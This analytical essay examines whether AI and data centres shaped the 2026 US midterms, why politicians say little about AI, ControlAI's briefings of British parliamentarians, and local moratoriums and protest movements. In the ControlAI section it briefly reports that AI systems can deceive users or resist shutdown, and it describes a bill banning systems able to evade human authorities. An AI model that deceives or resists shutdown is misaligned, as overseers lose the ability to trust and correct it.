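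Public opinion then turned quickly against data centres. In September 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found 44% in favour of them and 42% against. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and only 14% were willing to live near one, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The share of voters naming AI as a priority in Navigator's surveys reportedly rose from 7% to 21% in about a year. Navigator lets people choose five priorities, so the 21% did not necessarily put AI first. In its December 2025 survey, the list had 21 items, and the average item got about 22%. Three items tied at 7%, near the bottom, and an item at 21% would have come 11th. The increase was large, and it moved AI from near the bottom of the list to about the middle.

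By the autumn, polls still gave no sign that AI would dominate the election. In Wisconsin, Marquette's pollsters found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports a similar result from a September poll by the New York Times and Siena University, in which 61% opposed building more data centres but most prioritised other issues. In NBC's October poll, just 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue.

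Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even this 3% was remarkable, since practically nobody would have given that answer in 2024. It seems right about the direction of change, but a new issue can grow very fast and still affect few votes.

### What the exit polls found

The largest survey of midterm voters was the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 people in all 50 states. The polling firm SSRS ran it for the Associated Press and six media companies, including NBC and CBS, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). NBC and CBS also published exit polls under their own names. The three sets of results are very similar, but they may not be independent, because the same organisations were involved.

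*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them "a major factor". The combined 56% led to many headlines about a data-centre election. But on the same scale, according to Lundry, 90% gave one of those two answers for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. The order is similar if only "crucial" answers are counted. In the AP poll, about half of voters said corruption and the cost of living were crucial, and about a quarter said so of AI data centres.

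Ratings tend to overstate the importance of every issue, so comparing issues is more informative than the 56% figure. Most voters gave AI and data centres some weight, but clearly less than they gave to prices, corruption, the war or immigration.

It is also unclear what they were rating, and neither reported wording of NBC's question can show how many people voted on AI itself. Lundry says the question was about "AI and data centers", while the AP and CBS accounts refer to "AI data centers". Under the first wording, a voter worried about superintelligence and a voter worried about the water supply could both have answered "crucial". The second is mostly about buildings, so someone who feared the technology but had no opinion on where to build data centers might have given a low rating.

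Reports also differ on how many voters think AI will do more harm than good. NDTV Profit attributes a figure of two-thirds to the NBC exit poll, which asked whether AI would harm society more than it would help, but a figure of 57% has also circulated. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says only that "most voters" expected more harm than good, which fits either number. The gap could arise because exit pollsters revise their percentages as officials count more votes, or because a question that offers a neutral answer will produce fewer pessimists than one that forces a choice. TrueDot's 57% is a separate figure, the share who said data centres had influenced their vote.

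### Whether AI changed how people voted

Voters' answers to pollsters cast doubt on the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who, according to The Free Press Journal, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Donald Trump. About four in ten voters told the AP poll that they had voted to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) reports that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policy had gone too far and attacking Iran had been a mistake. People who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. With so much in their favour, the Democrats could have won comfortably without the issue of data centres.

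Voters may also have chosen a party before they settled on AI as a reason to vote for it. In Pew's October survey, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Concern about AI could have pushed people towards the Democrats, but committed Democrats could equally have adopted an issue that their candidates were using against Trump. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, report that opinions of data centres changed when a Politico poll linked the projects to Trump, so some people were evidently judging him as well as the projects.

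Researchers tried to separate these explanations with a survey of 1,000 adults in August. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics (TPM, 2026). This makes it less likely that party loyalty explains everything. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether opposition to data centres or support for Democrats came first, and anger at Trump could have increased both, even among voters of the same party.

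The best evidence that votes moved comes from people who live close to data centres. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats* carries an analysis by The Economist, which matched almost 150,000 respondents in its weekly YouGov survey with their nearest data centre. The analysts predicted each person's vote from demographic information to account for the kind of people who live near these sites. They found little difference until May. After that, Democratic support rose from 54% to 61% among people within 2 km of a data centre, and from 53% to 55% nationally. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 17% of those living nearby planned to vote for a Democrat, compared with 6% elsewhere.

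Because this analysis follows changes over time, a permanent difference between these places and the rest of the country can't easily explain the extra rise in Democratic support. But something else may have changed there after May, such as heavier Democratic campaigning, and the figures measure how people planned to vote rather than how they voted. The national effect was probably small, since relatively few Americans live so close to a data centre. If one voter in 20 did, the extra five-point rise among them would have added only a quarter of a point to the Democrats' national share.

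That fits the low rate of switching overall. According to The National Memo's *Poll* (2026), about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat in 2026, up from 5% in 2024, although people sometimes misremember or misreport their past votes. AI could still have influenced independents. It could also have persuaded some Republicans to stay home, which a survey of voters can't detect.

Evidence from the campaigns is ambiguous. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after attacking his opponent over data centres, but *Reason* notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* argues that Democrats had trouble standing out because candidates in both parties had turned against data centres. In the terms used earlier, *w* had risen but *d* had shrunk. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing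 to try a new issue, in which case the advertising didn't cause the poor results.

Voters also did not see the Democrats as the party to trust on AI. In the AP poll, voters were split on which party would handle it better, and in the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on data centres by 42% to 40%. This seriously weakens the claim that AI decided the election, because a voter who cares about an issue but sees no difference between the parties has no reason to switch over it.

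A small group can still decide a close race. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, so if 3% of the electorate switched from Republican to Democrat, the margin would change by six points, more than Brown's lead. But most people who put data centres first were probably not Republicans who switched. Republicans may well have lost votes near the sites because of data centres, and perhaps a few close contests, but there is little evidence that concern about AI as a technology decided the election.

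### Whether anger about data centres is concern about AI

Voters rejected data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures that November. Their reasons were mostly local. TrueDot's respondents worried most about higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harm from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). In the August survey, where opponents gave their reasons in their own words, 28% cited the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. In the Times/Siena poll, 32% cited water or the environment and 18% a dislike or distrust of AI.

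These polls disagree about how much electricity bills matter. A Harvard analysis, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, suggests why. The apparent link between expected electricity prices and opinions of data centres fell by about half once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. The effect people expected on their community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. Many people seem to be objecting to what a huge industrial site would do to their town, though bills are an easy reason to give a pollster.

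The polls agree quite well on the narrower question of AI. Between 13% and 18% gave harm from AI or distrust of it as a reason, however the pollsters asked. These people weren't necessarily concerned about *transformative* AI, since someone may distrust the industry because of chatbots or deepfakes.

People don't always state their deepest reason, though, and a local objection may be the only useful one. A planning board can refuse a permit because of noise or water, but not because a resident fears losing her job to a machine. Brookings argues that data centres have become a proxy for wider fears about AI, partly because companies decide how to introduce the technology but need local approval for a building. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Nazzaro and Frazin, likewise says the buildings represent voters' fear that AI will replace them. His group campaigns on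 AI safety, so it gains if politicians interpret the results that way.

The exit polls give this view some support. According to CBS News, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Party loyalty can't fully explain the opposition, because 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, as did 87% of Democrats. Dread of AI may lead people to oppose data centres, but they may also come to dislike AI through fighting one.

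Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in 2026, while opinions of AI barely moved in the Annenberg and Pew surveys. This timing suggests that fear of AI didn't cause the rise. However, most Americans were already uneasy about AI when the building boom reached their towns, and that unease may have made them less willing to accept the noise and expense.

Lundry thinks data centres stood in for the cost of living. He argues that voters can't reject grocery prices but can reject a large building that might raise their power bills. He also points out that 28% of TrueDot's respondents said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Those 28% were objecting at least partly to who gets to decide, a concern they share with supporters of public involvement in AI, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

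A politician can address most of these complaints without changing AI policy. Data center developers could pay for their own power lines, use less water and build farther from houses, while the rules on testing and releasing frontier models would still be decided with little public attention. Blocking data centers altogether could slow AI by limiting the computing power available to train it, whatever voters' reasons for opposing them, although some analysts expect companies to move their projects to other states.

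## Why politicians avoid the subject

The rules for frontier models may get little public attention partly because politicians rarely talk about them. People who want the public more involved often suspect that politicians believe AI is important but say less about it than that belief warrants, because speaking up would lose them votes. Silence is weak evidence of this motive, because a politician who has never thought about superintelligence is just as quiet as one who worries about it.

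### Who has made the claim

People who work in politics usually make a weaker claim, or one that mixes votes with money. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that party strategists had advised Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork told the newspaper that there was little upside in attracting $20 million of hostile spending, and that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Money matters here because it buys advertisements that lose candidates votes. After the midterms, Jacquez seemed to think the balance had changed, saying that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI money.

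An anonymous Democratic staffer in the House of Representatives, quoted in Axios' *inside democrats ai division*, saw "equal political risk" in condemning data centres, because the party might look one-sided. The staffer feared losing votes, but was talking only about that position, not AI in general.

In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a former congressman who ran again in southern Virginia writes that he decided not to raise AI for the first few months of his campaign. He wanted to earn voters' trust by talking about groceries, health care, rent and childcare. But voters asked him about AI at every event in his first week, and he concluded that he had been wrong.

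He had thought AI mattered but had kept quiet because he thought other subjects would help him more electorally. He doesn't describe a fear that mentioning AI would drive anyone away. His reason is probably a more common one for silence than fear, since candidates have limited time in front of an audience. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) similarly observes that AI was not a top issue for most voters and that politicians "tend to ignore sparks until they become fires".

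Some conservatives make the opposite accusation. Townhall's *Get Ready for the AI Whiplash* (2026) argues that candidates were predicting AI doom because voters are easy to frighten, and that they would drop the subject after the election. Both sides assume that politicians are trying to win votes, but they disagree about whether talking about AI wins or loses them.

### Other reasons for the same silence

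Politicians may avoid the subject of AI because they don't know much about it or lack the time to learn. They may see nothing they can do, or fear that people will laugh at them. They may not want to upset donors, or their party's leaders may have chosen a different line. The conservative outlet The Blaze offered that last explanation for Republicans in *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, arguing that President Trump's support for data centres silenced conservatives who would otherwise have objected.

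One way to tell these reasons apart is to look at what makes a politician start talking.

| Reason for silence | What should end it |
|---|---|
| Speaking would cost votes | More voters care about AI, or the politician no longer faces election |
| Ignorance | A good briefing, even if public opinion stays the same |
| Lack of time | More staff, or an outside group that does the work |
| Nothing to be done | A specific step within the politician's power |
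| Fear of ridicule | Respected colleagues speak first |
| Fear of donors | The donors leave the race, or the politician can do without them |
| Party leadership | The leaders change their line |

Confidential surveys, internal memos and memoirs would also help show why politicians avoid the subject. If they are protecting their votes, they should express more worry about AI in these sources than in their speeches, whereas ignorance would produce no such gap.

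A politician may have several reasons to avoid the subject, and a single event can change more than one of them. For example, a legislator may learn from one briefing both how AI works and that constituents are worried about it.

### When it pays to speak

A small calculation shows how a politician who cares only about votes could sensibly stay silent about AI one year and speak about it the next. All the inputs are invented, although two of them, 7% and 21%, match the shares of American voters who named AI as a priority in Navigator's surveys about a year apart.

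Suppose an election has 300,000 voters, of whom 7%, or 21,000, choose a candidate based on AI policy. Two-thirds of them want more regulation. A candidate who comes out for regulation gains 14,000 votes and loses 7,000, a net gain of 7,000. But speaking out provokes an attack campaign that loses the candidate another 12,000 votes. The candidate would end up 5,000 votes worse off than if they had stayed silent.

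Now suppose that 21% vote on AI. The candidate gains 42,000 votes and loses 21,000, a net gain of 21,000. The attack campaign still takes away 12,000 votes, leaving the candidate 9,000 better off.

More generally, let *N* be the number of voters, *s* the share who vote on AI, *r* the share of those who want regulation, and *A* the votes that the attack would cost. Speaking pays if:

*N* × *s* × (2*r* − 1) > *A*

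With the numbers above, raising the subject of AI benefits a candidate once more than 12% of voters base their vote on it. The formula does not include the candidate's own opinion of AI.

The result depends on assumptions that a real candidate would have to guess. If the attack had only an even chance of happening, the expected loss would fall to 6,000 votes, and speaking would gain more votes than it lost even at 7%. That chance may depend on the stage of the election. According to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two biggest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. The gain from speaking would disappear if the rival candidate also came out for regulation.

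The share of voters who base their vote on AI is the hardest number to estimate, because results in the midterm polls ranged from 3% to 56%, depending on the question. Two advisers could therefore give a candidate opposite advice while both claiming to follow the polls.

### What British parliamentarians knew

Some of the most detailed evidence on politicians' ignorance comes from ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings given between September 2024 and February 2026 by Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians. She met parliamentarians in person at 126 of the briefings and staff alone at the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern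 Irish legislatures 22%.

After the first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots occasionally, for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. One thought that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

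Politicians also had little help. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several people felt powerless. One interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Another asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI when governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

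A politician who knows ChatGPT only as a speechwriting aid is unlikely to be hiding a considered fear of superintelligence. Ignorance and lack of time therefore explain the silence of the parliamentarians ControlAI met better than electoral concerns do. This evidence is limited because nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew, and a politician may feign ignorance to let a visitor talk. ControlAI also has an interest in finding legislators uninformed, since it exists to inform them. Its sample leaves out everyone who ignored its emails, and those people may have known less or may have been avoiding the subject on purpose.

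### The word "extinction"

At each briefing, ControlAI asked attendees to publicly support a short statement. Staffers and MPs who saw it beforehand warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

The early warnings suggest that fear of ridicule was real, and the way support grew fits that explanation. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, García Martínez found that supporters introduced her to colleagues and each new signature took less effort. In May 2025, about one in three of the legislators she had met had signed. A later comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns, which lgonza co-wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rate of nearly one in two. Signing is less embarrassing when colleagues have already done it. However, ControlAI may also have improved its pitch,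 and people introduced by a friend are more likely to be sympathetic.

The statement is also milder than the warnings imply. It attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders, so signatories don't have to claim personally that AI might kill everyone. Signatories themselves describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems, so a Labour MP who signed would be asking only for Labour policy.

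Peers never face an election, so the House of Lords offers a rough test of the claim that politicians stay quiet to protect their votes. If fear of voters kept MPs quiet, peers should have been much more willing to sign. ControlAI had briefed somewhat more MPs than peers, yet its 93 signatories at Westminster in May 2026 were split almost equally between the two houses. Peers may therefore have been slightly more willing to sign, but the difference looks small, and some people signed without a briefing. Weaker party discipline in the Lords could also explain the difference.

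Pressure from voters doesn't explain many of the signatures either. Supporters in Britain sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these won over five to ten parliamentarians. The effect of the briefings is harder to interpret, because ControlAI also presented a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Some politicians may have signed because of what they learned about AI, and others because of the poll.

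### How the campaign compares with others

The same Effective Altruism Forum comparison covers ControlAI and eight other British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to a referendum on leaving the European Union. ControlAI had 125 signatories after 16 months, with about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there at the start. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to reach 246 signatories. Lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI was the fastest or nearly the fastest of the group.

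That conclusion depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of the 125 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge, the referendum campaign, signed up 87 in its first 12 months. In three and a half years, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion on climate change, about 118 a year, though signing a motion commits an MP to very little.

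ControlAI started with a much less familiar subject. When the People's Pledge launched, polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. It is impressive that ControlAI still matched Zero Hour's rate, but that doesn't make its campaign exceptional.

This comparison is also not fully independent. Its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose these ties and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Much of their information about the campaign came from ControlAI.

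### American local officials before the boom

Surveys can reach officials who might not answer a campaigner's email. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had come out. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

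Yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Many officials therefore had opinions about AI but didn't feel competent to act on them or see doing so as their job. This supports the explanations based on ignorance and powerlessness, though the researchers didn't ask whether officials kept their views from voters.

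These findings are now out of date. Data centres have since forced many local governments to make decisions connected with AI, and few officials in a town with a proposed site could still think the subject had nothing to do with them.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By September 2026 the government had still not brought forward a bill.

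Backbenchers have tried to legislate on AI themselves. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would ban the development of systems able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

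Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without the government's support. But any MP can now support a specific proposal, so if most continue to ignore it, the complaint that legislators can do nothing will be a less convincing excuse.

The economy is a more likely reason for the government's delay than fear of voters, because polls favour regulation. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues that Britain depends heavily on American technology investment, and that by limiting AI development it could lose any influence over the people who are really shaping the technology. This argument is weaker than it seems. A ban might drive companies away, but they already comply with rules in the much larger European market, and keeping influence by not regulating is only useful if the country then uses that influence.

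Ministers also hear far more often from the AI industry than from its critics. Lgonza's comparison counts at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison acknowledges that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence.

The change of prime minister in 2026 suggests that a politician who says little about AI may still act on it. Mint complained in *The AI backlash is only getting started* that Andy Burnham, then the prime-minister-in-waiting, had "barely said a word about AI". By the end of July, Burnham had taken office and appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The appointment could lead to regulation or simply to more investment,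 and Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, wants both.

### The American reversals of 2026

Voters' opinions in the United States changed quickly enough to show how politicians respond. The New Republic's *Trump?* reports that Republicans' net support (support minus opposition) for data centres in their own communities fell from 36 points in July 2025 to minus 30 in August 2026.

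Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once called his state "the epicenter of AI development". His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it the "wild west of data centers". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reports that Abbott then moved to restrict data centres in rural areas and take away their tax incentives. He also said that Texas would stop issuing new permits for them, though Nazzaro and Frazin report that an advocacy group found the state was still issuing some. Hinojosa, who went on to win the election, said the pause was "in name only".

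Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought Abbott might have done better with an earlier and stronger stand, but doubted it would have won him the election, given the size of the defeat. Republicans were losing for many other reasons, so the result is weak evidence about whether a reversal wins votes.

The Republican senator Jon Husted had courted data centres for years as Ohio's lieutenant governor. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, privately warned AI companies that his defeat could weaken support for data centres nationwide, and called the issue an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". This is the kind of evidence required to support the vote-protection claim, because it shows party strategists privately worrying about votes. But they responded by pressing the industry to improve its message, which is different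 from telling a candidate to keep quiet about a danger he privately recognised.

Democrats changed course as well. In December 2025 Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, defended building AI infrastructure by arguing that the alternative was letting "communist China" develop AI, according to Semafor's *China's AI threat becomes bipartisan issue* (2025). The following summer he imposed sweeping restrictions on data centres after his Republican opponent accused him of being too welcoming to developers.

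These reversals are hard to explain by ignorance, since Abbott and Shapiro had dealt with the industry for years. Trump had not changed his position, and he said Abbott had made a mistake, according to World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見*, which relays a Washington Post analysis. The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) found that Republicans' public statements about data centres still turned sharply negative in six months. Loyalty to the president did not stop these Republicans from changing their position when enough voters cared.

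So votes do influence politicians' positions on data centres. But most of those who changed sides had previously promoted data centres, often with apparent conviction, rather than stayed silent. There is no sign that they had secretly been worried.

### Did they also talk about superintelligence?

Candidates did talk about data centres. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates ran digital advertisements on the subject. An NPR analysis in WYSO's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent over $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and August, with the spending split almost equally between the parties. Most of these advertisements argued that data centres get too many tax breaks, push up electricity bills and need reining in.

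Politicians can criticise data centres without taking a position on AI itself. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown told voters that big corporations "devour your land" and "suck up your water" for their data centres. James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, also talked about water and utility bills.

Some candidates did talk about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), an advocacy group's study of 136 races in which Democrats campaigned on holding technology companies to account, found some advertisements that warned of AI's dangers, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a former technology investor, made AI a central part of his re-election campaign, according to Birnbaum and Allison in *Data centres to deepfakes*. He talked about jobs and about whether robots would take over. But he had also said at an Axios event that legislators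 badly needed help from people in the AI field to work out what to do.

The most direct comparison comes from Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). In August Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". It also asked about a moratorium on data centres. About half didn't respond. Only one directly answered the question about Sanders's call, and none endorsed it.

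Several of the same people took a hard line on data centres. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a House bill for a moratorium, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology. Ro Khanna supported a pause on construction in three states but also did not directly address Sanders's proposal.

Most of these politicians probably avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposed halt because they didn't yet know which position would be popular. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suspected that they were waiting for the midterm results. Ignorance is a weak explanation, because they have larger staffs than a British MP and Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley. Fear of ridicule or of donors could explain why nobody endorsed a halt, but not why so few criticised one, since criticism would have pleased the industry.

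This is some of the best evidence for the vote-protection claim, but it is still thin. Politicians often ignore journalists' questionnaires, and someone could take the risks seriously but still reject a proposal as extreme as halting AI development. Axios did not ask whether the politicians were worried about superintelligence. If they were waiting for the midterms, they learned a good deal from the results about data centres but very little about how voters would treat a candidate who wanted to stop companies from building more powerful AI.

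## Public movements and the pressure they exert

Politicians changed their positions on data centres in 2026 largely because residents of hundreds of places had organised against the centres. Most Americans worry about AI, but nobody has organised on that scale against the training of more powerful models. A shared concern doesn't produce an organisation by itself, because each member of a large group has little reason to do the work of organising.

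### Why industries organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost. But if $20 million of lobbying cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, a company that spent the money would save $100 million on average. If donations supporting the rule worked equally well, a citizen who gave $20 would raise her own expected gain by about a two-thousandth of a cent. She would also be protected by the rule if other people paid and she gave nothing. The problem affects even citizens who understand the subject perfectly.

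Olson thought large groups overcame the free-rider problem mainly by forcing people to contribute or by offering members something that outsiders couldn't get, such as a trade union's legal help. He underrated anger, duty and the pleasure of joining in, which have brought many people onto the streets since he wrote in 1965. But his theory predicts well which groups will find it easiest to organise, which are small ones whose members each have a lot at stake.

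Angela Huffman, a farmer who heads the watchdog group Farm Action, helped collect signatures against a proposed data centre outside Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, quotes her as saying that people already knew about the issue and were worried, so the only difficulty was reaching them in time.

Many opponents could also use existing organisations. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Levy (2026) reports that conservative farmers and ranchers have joined left-leaning environmentalists to protect water and farmland. Construction workers also have a lot at stake, so union members often defend the projects at council meetings.

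### How a movement can influence decisions

A movement can make politicians discuss a subject they would rather ignore. Truthout (2026) reports that, after the midterms, Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar urged the new House to make AI regulation a top priority and have AI executives testify. That puts AI on the agenda but doesn't determine what Congress will do about it.

Movements can also threaten politicians' jobs. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre. In Festus, Missouri, residents voted out every incumbent on the city council, in large part over a $6 billion project, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). A few votes can decide a council seat, so local groups can make this threat much more easily than national ones.

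Local groups can stop a data centre without persuading federal politicians. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opposition had blocked eight projects and delayed nine between March and June 2025. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives their combined value as $98 billion. That total is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the delayed projects may have opened later, and five technology companies alone expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

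Movements can also change what people inside companies and governments dare to say. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that people often hide opinions they think are unpopular, so a view can seem rare even when many hold it. Each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. This may explain why British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement more readily once their colleagues had signed.

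### Protest groups and open letters

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. It organises legal protests and encourages supporters to lobby their representatives. A smaller group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

These groups are much smaller than the opposition to data centres. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer. One demand was for company leaders to commit to a pause if everyone else paused. This demand is a sensible response to the fear of losing a race, but it is hard to draw a crowd for a promise that might never require anyone to do anything. Olson's theory also predicts a small turnout, since everyone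 would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, including those who stayed at home.

Open letters require less effort from their supporters, who can sign in a minute. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A conservative or a progressive could therefore sign without appearing to join the other side. But these signatories would probably disagree on most other questions, including which agency should enforce a ban.

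Signing a public statement may commit the signer to little. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, but their companies kept building more powerful models. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

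Employees have more leverage than most signatories because they are few, know one another and are hard to replace. Their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", therefore exerts a different kind of pressure. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The OpenAI episode shows that employees won't necessarily use their leverage to promote caution. Many own shares in their companies, and a letter doesn't oblige anyone to stop work.

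### Counting the local bans and votes

Truthout reports that more than 500 American jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary pauses on data centres before the election. The technology publication The Information reached a similar count, finding 300 in late June 2026 and over 500 in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure.

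Other trackers found far fewer. In August the law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local bans or restrictions on data centers (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). The National League of Cities listed 76 local governments, including some that had tried and failed to pass a moratorium or ban, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026). Bridges found at least 20 moratoriums proposed since 2025 across all levels of government (*The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, 2026).

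The lowest counts are certainly incomplete, since Georgia and Maine alone had about 60 restrictions. Nearly 40 local governments in Georgia had approved moratoriums, and at least 21 municipalities in Maine had similar restrictions. The Information's figure is more believable because it searched legal documents and local news reports. But 500 is best read as the approximate number of places that have adopted a restriction at some point, because moratoriums expire, and Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) reports that several jurisdictions withdrew or replaced theirs after developers sued. Only three of the 76 that the National League of Cities counted were permanent bans. The United States has about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so 500 is little more than 1% of them, though most have probably never received a proposal.

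The counts of data centre ballot measures are easier to reconcile. On 3 November, voters considered 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) explains that the widely quoted figure of 46 out of 47 comes from Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, and covers all of 2026. The difference is six earlier votes, all in favour of limits, reported in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

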